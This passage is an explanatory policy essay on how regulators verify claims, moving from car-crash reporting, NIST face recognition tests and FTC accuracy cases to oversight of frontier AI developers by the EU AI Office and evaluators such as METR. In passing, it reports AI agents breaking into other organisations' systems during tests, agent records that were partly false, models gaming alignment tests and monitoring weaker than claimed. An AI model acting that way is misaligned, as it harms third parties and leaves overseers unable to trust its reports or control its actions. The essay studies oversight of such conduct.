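NHTSA began investigating Waymo in May 2024 after 22 incidents, some of which Waymo had reported under the order. Its robotaxis had hit gates, chains and other obstacles that a competent driver would have avoided. The investigation led to a recall a year later, in which Waymo updated the software on 1,212 vehicles.

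NHTSA can also check a claim without waiting for a crash. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and told NHTSA that the car met all applicable safety standards. The same day NHTSA opened an audit of the technical data behind that statement (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit will look at how much Tesla relied on a decision that some of the standards did not apply to a car without conventional controls.

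### What cars have that language models lack

Some commenters wanted NHTSA to have the reports independently verified. It refused, reasoning that verification would delay the reports, which are useful because they arrive while the evidence is fresh. NHTSA can do without this verification because it also learns about crashes from police reports, news stories and drivers' complaints, which its staff compare with the companies' reports.

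A serious crash on a public road leaves a damaged vehicle and often an injured person. Police, ambulance crews and insurers keep their own records of it, and passers-by may film it. The company controls none of this evidence, so if it does not report the crash, a police file may still show that it happened.

A language model's failures seldom leave as much evidence outside the company as a car crash does. If a chatbot talks someone into stopping their medicine, no police officer attends, and the conversation may exist only on the developer's servers and the user's phone. Hugging Face had its own logs of the 2026 attack, but when an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, no outside victim has logs. Robotaxis, including Cruise's, also record their surroundings continuously, whereas the records of OpenAI's agents were incomplete and partly false.

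NHTSA can also order a recall if a manufacturer won't start one. California's emergency office has no such power over AI models. Recalling a model that runs on its developer's servers would be easier than recalling a car, since the developer can change it for everyone at once, but no regulator can recall the copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

NHTSA's refusal to require reports of near misses is also less suitable for frontier models than for cars. The agency receives thousands of crash reports a year, enough to find patterns without data on near misses. A regulator of frontier models may see only a handful of serious incidents a year.

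## Accuracy claims: government face recognition tests and consumer-protection cases

NHTSA's crash counts can't be turned into error rates, because companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. For face recognition software, a US agency, NIST, measures error rates itself. It runs the programs on photographs their makers cannot see and publishes the scores by company name, whereas its centre for frontier models, CAISI, publishes few of its results. If a company advertises an accuracy figure it can't support, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general can take action under consumer-protection law.

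### How NIST tests face recognition

To enter the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, a developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing how it works. NIST (2020) calls these entries "black-box libraries". This arrangement lets the developer protect its trade secrets without NIST having to share its test photographs. The evaluation has no closing date, and in the main tracks each developer can enter once every four months. By March 2026 it covered more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

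In the basic test, the software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats them as showing the same person. It can make a false match, which accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, or a false non-match, which rejects two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The owner of the system sets the threshold, as NIST notes. A claim of "99 per cent accuracy" therefore means little unless the company gives both error rates at the same threshold.

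One algorithm in the March 2026 results had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of 0.000001. If an airport used it at that setting and got the same error rates, the gates would turn away about 108 of every 10,000 travellers carrying their own passports. If 10,000 people each tried a random stranger's passport, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that any of them got through. Real impostors would succeed more often, because they would choose a passport belonging to someone who looked like them.

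The same false match rate makes an error more likely when police search a database. If they compare one photograph with those of a million strangers, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 63 per cent. NIST tests these one-to-many searches separately.

### Why the photographs are secret

A developer that had the test photographs could train its software on them. In the extreme case, the software could memorise the answers, get a perfect score and then fail on new faces. A developer could also try 20 slightly different versions and advertise the best, whose lead might be mostly luck. The four-month wait makes this harder by limiting a developer to about three entries per track a year.

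Keeping the test photographs secret also stops a company from choosing ones that flatter its algorithm. For a study of demographic differences, NIST used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people to test nearly 200 algorithms. Many of the algorithms produced significantly more false matches for African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones, and more for women than for men. A company that tested only on its own staff might never notice these differences. Biometric Update's *Biometric testing* describes "persistent demographic disparities" in the results of September 2026.

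### What a NIST score leaves out

The most accurate results tend to come from good photographs. Mugshots, for example, are taken with carefully controlled lighting and camera angles (Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*). NIST also uses harder images, such as webcam photographs, but in 2024 it had no suitable data for testing selfies or scans of driving licences. Its tests of whether software can detect a spoof, such as a printed photograph held up to the camera, were on hold (Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*). A bank that identifies customers by selfie therefore can't assume it will get the published error rates.

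The entries are also prototypes from developers' research laboratories, so the product on sale may differ. A careful buyer would ask whether NIST had tested the exact version on offer. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) say in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* that naming a product in the results is not a recommendation.

Entry in NIST's tests is voluntary, so a company with a weak product can stay out. Government buyers could change that by refusing to consider software without a recent NIST score.

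### IntelliVision and "zero bias"

IntelliVision, a Californian company, makes face recognition software that people use to access home security systems. In December 2024 the FTC accused it of making claims it couldn't support. The complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, relied partly on NIST's results.

| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's evidence |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Outside NIST's top 100 for false non-matches in December 2023 |
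| "Zero gender or racial bias" | NIST found different error rates by sex and region of birth |
| Trained on millions of faces | Trained on about 100,000 people, with altered copies of their images |
| A photo or video cannot fool it | The company's own testing was too weak to support this |

IntelliVision chose to enter the NIST evaluation in 2019, 2022 and 2023. If it had stayed out, the FTC would have had less evidence against it. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the company came 74th and 95th in NIST's one-to-many track, which makes the ranking a little less damning, but neither place justifies "one of the highest". NIST's tests could not have checked the claim about training data, because running a finished program doesn't show how many faces its makers trained it on.

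Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company can break it by making a factual claim without adequate evidence, even if the claim later turns out to be true. The FTC therefore had to prove only that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for claiming that a photograph couldn't fool its software, not that the claim was false.

The word "bias" was harder to assess because people disagree about what it means. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) declined to choose a definition and argued that a company which uses the word without defining it must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation. That is a good rule, and it would also apply to the "unbiased" hiring software in the earlier example. A company would be safer naming the measure and giving the result.

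IntelliVision settled under a consent order described in the Federal Register's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). The order requires the company to have "competent and reliable testing" before it makes claims about accuracy, bias or spoofing. The company must record how many images and people it used in its tests, where they came from, and any information that contradicts the results. The order lasts 20 years but includes no fine.

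### Workado and the 98 per cent detector

Workado sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company advertised 98.3 per cent accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had done no training itself. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, to recognise research abstracts written by ChatGPT, and had posted it on Hugging Face.

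The students had also published their test results. Workado took its 98.3 per cent figure from the model's performance on academic writing, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other ordinary prose. On a mixture of human- and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 per cent, and it recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written text.

If half of the test texts were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the model must have been right about roughly 96 per cent of the human ones. It would then seldom label human text as AI-written but miss nearly half of the AI text. The FTC's complaint compares this to a coin toss, which understates the model's performance, because a coin toss would also mislabel half of the human texts. An FTC press release wrongly gave the accuracy on general text as "just 53 percent". The correct overall figure was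 already damaging to Workado, and the FTC should be more careful with accuracy figures when it penalises companies for loose ones.

The FTC did not need to run its own tests for this case because results contradicting the advertised claims were available online. But the final order came in August 2025, more than a year after the advertisements had ended.

The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* requires the company to have reliable evidence each time it makes a claim about how well its detectors work. It must keep its test data, records of how it separated them from the training data, and its reasons for thinking the test resembles customers' use. The FTC can require Workado to hand over the records within ten days, and FTC staff can pose as customers. Workado must also email its subscribers about the settlement. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine.

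Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The FTC refused, saying its evidence requirements were enough. Workado therefore still chooses the tester and the test, although officials can inspect both afterwards. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the evidence for a claim online within a day of making it. The final order omits this requirement, so customers will find it harder to judge Workado's next accuracy figure for themselves.

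### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact). In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced that this and similar figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The announcement did not include an error rate of its own.

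A year earlier, Pieces Technologies (2023) had claimed a rate of less than 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000. Its chief executive said then that the rate was improving rapidly, so a hundredfold improvement is not impossible, but supporting that claim would take a hundred times as much checking.

Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and doctors check *n* summaries chosen at random. The chance that they find no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent. So *np* must be at least the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, and *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. The same rule gave the upper limits of 1 per cent for the 300 failed break-ins and 1.2 per cent for Utah's 250 prescription renewals, discussed earlier.

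| Claimed failure rate | Checks needed, with no failures | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 2.5 million hours |

For Pieces' claim, that is more than 12 years of full-time work for one doctor. A single failure would raise the number of checks needed to about 474,000. Pieces had plenty of summaries to check, since Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had produced more than 5.4 million. The expensive part is the doctors. NIST can test for much rarer errors cheaply, because 10,000 photographs of different people make almost 50 million pairs and NIST already knows the right answer for each. (The pairs are not fully independent,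 so they are worth somewhat less than 50 million separate trials.)

Pieces used a second AI to reduce the work of reviewing summaries. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks summaries at random, the second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a doctor reviews those. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it can undercount them. If the second AI misses half of the severe hallucinations, the true rate is twice the measured one. Doctors would have to read a large sample of the summaries it passed to find out how many it misses.

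Texas law bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" (Orrick, *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement*, 2024) and allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims*, 2024). Attorney General Ken Paxton settled with Pieces without a penalty. If Pieces advertises accuracy figures, it must now disclose what they mean and how it calculated them. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one.

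Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its error rate. It also says the industry has no standard way to classify hallucinations. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason to publish the definition of "severe" beside the number, since companies can define the term as broadly or narrowly as they like. According to the spokesperson, the company gave investigators an interview and extensive documents. If the investigators did not test the software, they could judge whether Pieces had enough evidence for its rate, but not what the true rate was.

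### The FTC under Ferguson

With Ferguson as chair, the FTC has continued to pursue false claims about AI products while dropping a case about what customers might do with one. In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a feature that generated product reviews. Ferguson dissented. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, its first such action under the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

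The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the original complaint never showed that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr. It adds that the FTC will still act against companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". This distinction is reasonable and leaves the IntelliVision and Workado orders in place. But the Rytr order lasted only a year, which shows that later commissioners can set aside a 20-year order long before it expires.

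In another accuracy case, the FTC (2026) finalised orders in August 2026 requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

In a more doubtful proposal from July 2026, the FTC warned that companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with state AI laws, such as Colorado's, may be deceiving consumers (Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Congress has curbed the FTC's powers before, after the agency tried to restrict television advertising to children in 1978 (Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, 2026). In the Workado case, the FTC could compare an advertised number with a measured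 one, but under this proposal it might have to decide which of two answers to a disputed question was accurate, and there is often no test for that.

It isn't settled how much evidence a company needs to support even an ordinary performance claim. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

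### Rare and catastrophic failures

Officials can check a claim about accuracy on an everyday task by repeating the task and counting the mistakes. This becomes impractical when failures are rare. A developer would need 30 million checked conversations to support a claim that its model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon less than once in 10 million conversations. Experts would have to judge the difficult ones.

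Even that would be the wrong test, because the 3/*p* rule assumes that the sample resembles real use, and attackers don't ask random questions. Someone who finds one wording that gets past a model's safeguards can reuse it and share it, yet a random sample of 30 million ordinary conversations might not contain it. Testers have to search for such failures deliberately, and if they find none, no simple formula converts their effort into a failure rate.

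The FTC's rule on evidence could still help with safety claims. A developer that advertised a model as unable to help with a weapon would struggle to show adequate grounds for "unable", and officials would not have to build a weapon to prove the claim wrong. The developer could avoid the problem by describing its tests more modestly, which would be an improvement, or by saying nothing. Consumer law is also a poor fit for a model that only the developer's staff use, since no customer has bought anything, but California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not depend on a sale.

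Consumer-protection cases are also slow. Workado had stopped offering its $49-a-month detector subscription a year before the FTC ordered it to email the subscribers. If a developer's claim about a catastrophic risk were false, a correction a year later might come too late to help.

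## The powers, staff and access that checking requires

The FTC could contradict Workado's accuracy figure because students had already posted the real results online. When no such results are public, officials need legal power to see the evidence and enough skilled staff to understand it, and few of the bodies in the earlier cases have both.

### Powers and resources compared

In this table, "by agreement" means that the company has to consent.

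| Body | Demand records | Test the product | Enter premises | Stop the product | Fine | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (models) | Yes | Yes | No clear right | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 36 people in the enforcement unit (July 2026); EU budget |
| California's emergency office | No | No | No | No | Only the Attorney General can seek one, up to $1 million per violation | State budget |
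| New York's new office | Partly, by writing rules | No | No | No | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Fees on large developers |
| CAISI (US) | By agreement | By agreement, or if the model is public | By agreement | No | No | Up to $10 million (2024); federal budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement, or if the model is public | By agreement | No | No | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff (2025); UK government |
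| China's CAC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | State budget |
| FDA (medical devices) | Yes | Seldom; it reviews the maker's tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Federal budget and company fees |
| NHTSA (cars) | Yes | Yes, once on sale | Yes | Yes, by recall | Up to about $139 million for related violations | Federal budget |
| FTC | Yes | Yes, by buying it | No | By order or through a court | Seldom for a first offence | Federal budget and fees |

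The British institute probably has the strongest technical team of the bodies that deal with frontier models, but it has no legal power over any developer. The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the Western bodies, but only a few dozen people to use them. California's emergency office has neither a comparable technical team nor comparable powers, and it is unclear how many of its staff read AI reports. New York has not yet had to show how many people its fees will pay for.

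The older product regulators are well equipped to check claims. Congress gave the FDA and NHTSA their main powers decades before ChatGPT, after drugs, medical devices and cars had injured many people.

### Thirty-six people in Brussels

Days before the Commission's powers over models took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff. Three days later, the Associated Press reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, and that the Commission reserved the right to interview company staff during investigations (McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). It isn't clear whether the 38 were in addition to the 36 or a slightly different count of the same team. The whole Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but many of them promote AI or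 write guidance.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to increase the enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary of their letter, predicts that until then officials will mostly follow up complaints and seldom pick companies for routine audits.

The 36 officials could answer roughly one hard question per company per year, judging by the time METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic last autumn. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. If each official works 44 weeks a year and spends a third of that time on investigations of this depth, the unit could finish about 19 a year. The US Commerce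 Department once expected its own reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would allow roughly one investigation each. This assumes that the unit's staff are as good as METR's and that every company cooperates as Anthropic did. That is more than the headlines about 36 people suggest, but very little when a company releases several models a year.

A separate open letter from November 2026, mentioned earlier, asks EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and evaluation results. As Uuk summarizes it, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They ask the EU to back Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for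 AI.

To check compute, the Office needs evidence from outside the training logs, such as electricity records. If a data centre draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site is running about 71,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, the site could reach 10^26 operations in about 40 days. If the company reported only 10^25, an official with the electricity bills could ask what the chips did for the other 36 days. The official would still need the logs, because the bills wouldn't show which model the chips were training, or whether they were training one at all, but the logs would have to match the bills.

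National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, are further behind. *EU's AI Act 'Teeth Pulled' by Digital Omnibus Deferring High-Risk Obligations* (Callahan, 2026) reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated theirs by June 2026. Callahan's outlet is minor, but Niestadt, in a briefing for the European Parliament, confirms that late designations were among the reasons for amending the Act. These authorities will also have competing jobs. Ahern notes that the Act expects member states to help innovators and explain the law as well as to supervise and enforce it. Helping and explaining can easily take up all of a small staff's time.

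### What METR learned from access to Anthropic

The public seldom sees what an outsider learns from reading a company's internal documents. Anthropic's risk reports are an exception, because the company publishes one version and has shown METR another.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three METR staff, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) The reviewers worked only from the internal report, without interviews or logs. That report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

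Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but they put this down mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". For a government, the reason the risk is low matters more than the verdict. Good monitoring by the developer may keep the next model safe too, but safety that comes from a model's limited capabilities lasts only until the developer trains a more capable one.

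METR got much deeper access for its study of AI-driven research. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as significant, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

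The public sentence was not false, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know how close the company was to its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

Access did not produce a precise answer either. Bot Mutiny reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times was also quite possible. The figure was 1.9 on the benchmark index behind the estimate, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Inspectors will often be unable to give a yes or no answer.

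Preparing for an outside inspection can also help a company find problems it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Its AI-run search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

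The July count was wrong, apparently in good faith, and METR did not have to find the error. Staff who must hand a complete set of records to an outsider have to work out what a complete set is. A regulator could get some of this benefit from a well-drafted request for records, even if its staff never read all of them.

Outside review can also improve a developer's claim. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of an Anthropic report from February. METR used non-public material and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It later issued an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

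All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. The company could have vetoed publication of the October review or cut any passage from it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it did neither. They expected different terms in future. The EU AI Office could legally demand the same internal report, while California's emergency office could only ask for it.

### Would a fine deter a company from hiding an incident?

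A company that considers concealing an incident can compare the benefit of silence (*B*) with the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection (*p*) multiplied by the fine (*F*). Concealment is no longer worthwhile when *p* × *F* is greater than *B*.

In a hypothetical example, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would gain $10 million by hiding a reportable incident, because announcing it would delay a product launch.

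| Chance of detection | Expected penalty with California's $1 million cap | Expected penalty with a fine of 3% of turnover ($600 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $6 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $600 million |

California's fine cannot deter this company even if detection is certain. The cap applies to each violation, so a cover-up that also involved false statements would cost more, but the state would need to prove more than ten violations for the fines to exceed the gain. With the turnover fine, the company should report once the chance of detection exceeds 10/600, or about 1.7 per cent.

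The table also shows the value of more staff. If new investigators raised the chance of detection from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected penalty under the turnover rule would rise from 6 million to 12 million dollars, and hiding the incident would no longer be profitable. In California, hiding it would remain profitable even with the same investigators, unless the legislature raised the cap on penalties.

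Real cases are more complicated than this calculation. Three per cent is the EU's maximum fine, and if the Commission normally imposed a tenth of that, the chance of detection would have to be about 17 per cent to deter concealment. A company can also contest a fine for years. But the fine may be the smallest part of what it loses, as Cruise found when California suspended its permits. The calculation also applies only to a company that knows about the incident. The threat of a fine could not have made Anthropic disclose its fourth break-in in July, because the company hadn't noticed it.

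### Hiring at public pay

Most people with the skills to test a frontier model could also build one, so governments compete with AI companies to hire them. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. That is high for the civil service, but experienced researchers at the leading companies can earn several times as much, including shares.

Some specialists will accept a lower government salary because they think the work matters, and the British institute has recruited well on that basis. Governments can also borrow specialists for a few months or charge developers for supervision, as New York plans to. The cost is small relative to the size of the industry. If the EU hired the 124 extra people that the think tanks want, at an assumed €200,000 a year each including overheads, it would spend about €25 million a year, roughly 4 per cent of the largest possible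 fine on a single company with €20 billion in turnover. Pay scales and slow recruitment look like bigger obstacles than the total cost.

Governments that hire from the industry also have to worry about where those people work next. Contributors to the Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues have moved to laboratories and to California's emergency office, which shows how small the field is. An official who hopes for a job at a laboratory may be lenient with it, and one who has just left a laboratory may still see its problems the way its managers do. A ban on taking such jobs for a year or two after leaving government would help with the first problem but deter some good candidates.

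### Can an evaluator be independent of the company that lets it in?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. The company announced in October that the access had begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and gives conditions for independence, such as holding no equity in the company.

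*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts people from these companies. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

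The last point is the most important, and METR can't resolve it through its own conduct. The criticism about social ties is fair by the standards of accountancy, where an auditor who was a close friend of the client's managers would have to step aside. But METR has published several conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which is some evidence that the ties don't decide the results. Two and a half people could not have watched the whole company, but bank supervisors don't do that either, and the team still found out a good deal in eleven weeks.

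A legal right of access would address the most serious pressure on evaluators. If a regulator appointed them and the company could not dismiss them, they would not have to fear losing their invitation, though their friendships at the company would still matter.

### Trade secrets and stolen data

The public may learn little even from an evaluator with excellent access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

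This reason is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could well make the race between companies more dangerous and would certainly help its competitors. A reader can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction. METR could at least disclose that the company had used its right to redact, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Governments could easily copy this. California, for example, requires companies to describe what they leave out of their published frameworks, but it doesn't require an independent person who has read the full text to confirm the description.

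Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of measuring whether an AI system might escape human control is too young to justify talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to game the test. If evaluators base their verdicts on secret evidence, other researchers can't criticise their reasoning, and the methods won't improve.

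An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it says it ran, kept the logs it promised to keep and gave outsiders the two weeks of access it advertised. These claims are worth auditing now, but auditors can't currently verify claims such as "our models will not try to seize control". A certificate that a company did the testing, logging and sharing it promised should not be treated as a certificate that its models will not try to seize control.

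Companies also worry that governments will fail to protect what they submit. An office that held several developers' unredacted safety plans and test results would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and a small regulator may have worse security than the companies do. The simplest protection is to leave the material where it is. Officials can read documents at the company and test models on its machines, taking away only their notes and a digital fingerprint of each file, so that nobody can later swap the file for another without being detected. This makes the work slower and more awkward, and it shows the company more of what the officials are looking at.

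### Overlapping laws and federal preemption

A single break-in by an AI agent could soon require reports to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and to the EU on a third timetable. The White House task force also insists on being told immediately. Each office defines an incident differently. Companies reasonably complain that their engineers will be filling in forms when they should be fixing the fault.

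A common form would remove most of the burden of reporting the same event to several authorities. The overlap is also useful, because a company has to keep its accounts consistent and officials who compare them can spot a detail that one report includes and another omits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned from another agency how the Cruise crash ended. For such exchanges to become routine, agencies would need permission to share confidential reports.

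Preemption would remove the overlap. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can reserve a whole subject for itself. The president cannot preempt state laws alone, so in a December 2025 executive order he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and urged Congress to legislate.

The argument for one national rule is good in principle. Model weights and attacks on infrastructure are national security matters, and a federal agency can see intelligence that California's government cannot. It would also be odd if the rules on the country's most powerful technology depended on which two or three states legislated first.

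The difficulty is what Congress would put in place of the state laws. In October 2026 commentators discussed a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that it would override significant parts of state law and, despite some good provisions, seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists Calvin's criticisms and adds that he thinks the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. Amodei replied to Calvin, conceding that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. He also pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53, which he said the company had wanted to be stronger.

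A bill that cancelled the state duties and relied on voluntary accords would further reduce American officials' already limited ability to check AI developers' claims. Congress could avoid this by overriding a state duty only where a federal duty at least as strict replaces it. Companies would still have a single form to file, and states could keep legislating on anything Congress left out.

### Three designs

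Governments that want better checking have three main models to choose from, all with precedents in other industries.

**An expert regulator** employs its own specialists, has a legal right to records and models, and can order changes. The EU AI Office is the nearest example for frontier models. A single body can follow a claim from the first report to the fine, and it gets better with each case. But as already described, it must hire scarce specialists and resist pressure from both the companies and its own government. It may also defend its past decisions, for example by playing down the failure of a model it had cleared.

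**Licensed private auditors** would do most of the checking under this second design, while a government body set their standards, inspected their work and withdrew the licences of bad auditors. The United States supervises the auditing of company accounts this way. After the Enron fraud, in which the auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to supervise auditors. This design avoids the hiring problem because private firms can pay market salaries and expand quickly. California has taken a first step with its laws on verification organisations and auditor registration.

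But the client normally picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for awkward findings may get little work. The regulator can fix this by assigning an auditor to each developer, paying it from a common fund and changing it every few years. Cotra's objection is also strongest here. An accountant can check a company's books against detailed rules, while an AI auditor has few agreed rules to apply and would often have to rely on its own judgement. For now, licensing is most useful for narrower work, such as confirming that a test environment has no route to the internet.

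**A separate accident investigator** would act only after something had gone wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence and question witnesses about a plane crash, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to fear speaking openly. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can find the aviation regulator at fault.

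That independence would have been useful in July 2026, when the British institute had to investigate its own test. An investigator could also have chosen its own questions at OpenAI and started with what happened in May. It would need relatively few staff because it would take only the worst cases. Its published findings would give auditors and regulators some of the settled knowledge that Cotra finds missing. But it could investigate an accident only after someone knew about it, and it would not check claims about models that have not yet failed.

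These designs complement each other more than they compete. A regulator with legal access has to come first, because neither an auditor nor an investigator can do much if the company may refuse to open its files. The EU already has that access for models, so any new money there is probably best spent on testers. California would gain most from a power to demand documents, which costs almost nothing to enact and would let its emergency office follow up on what developers tell it. An investigator could come later and stay small. Because it could not give orders and would otherwise be easy to ignore, it would also need a rule like the one in US transport law, which gives the transportation secretary 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing.
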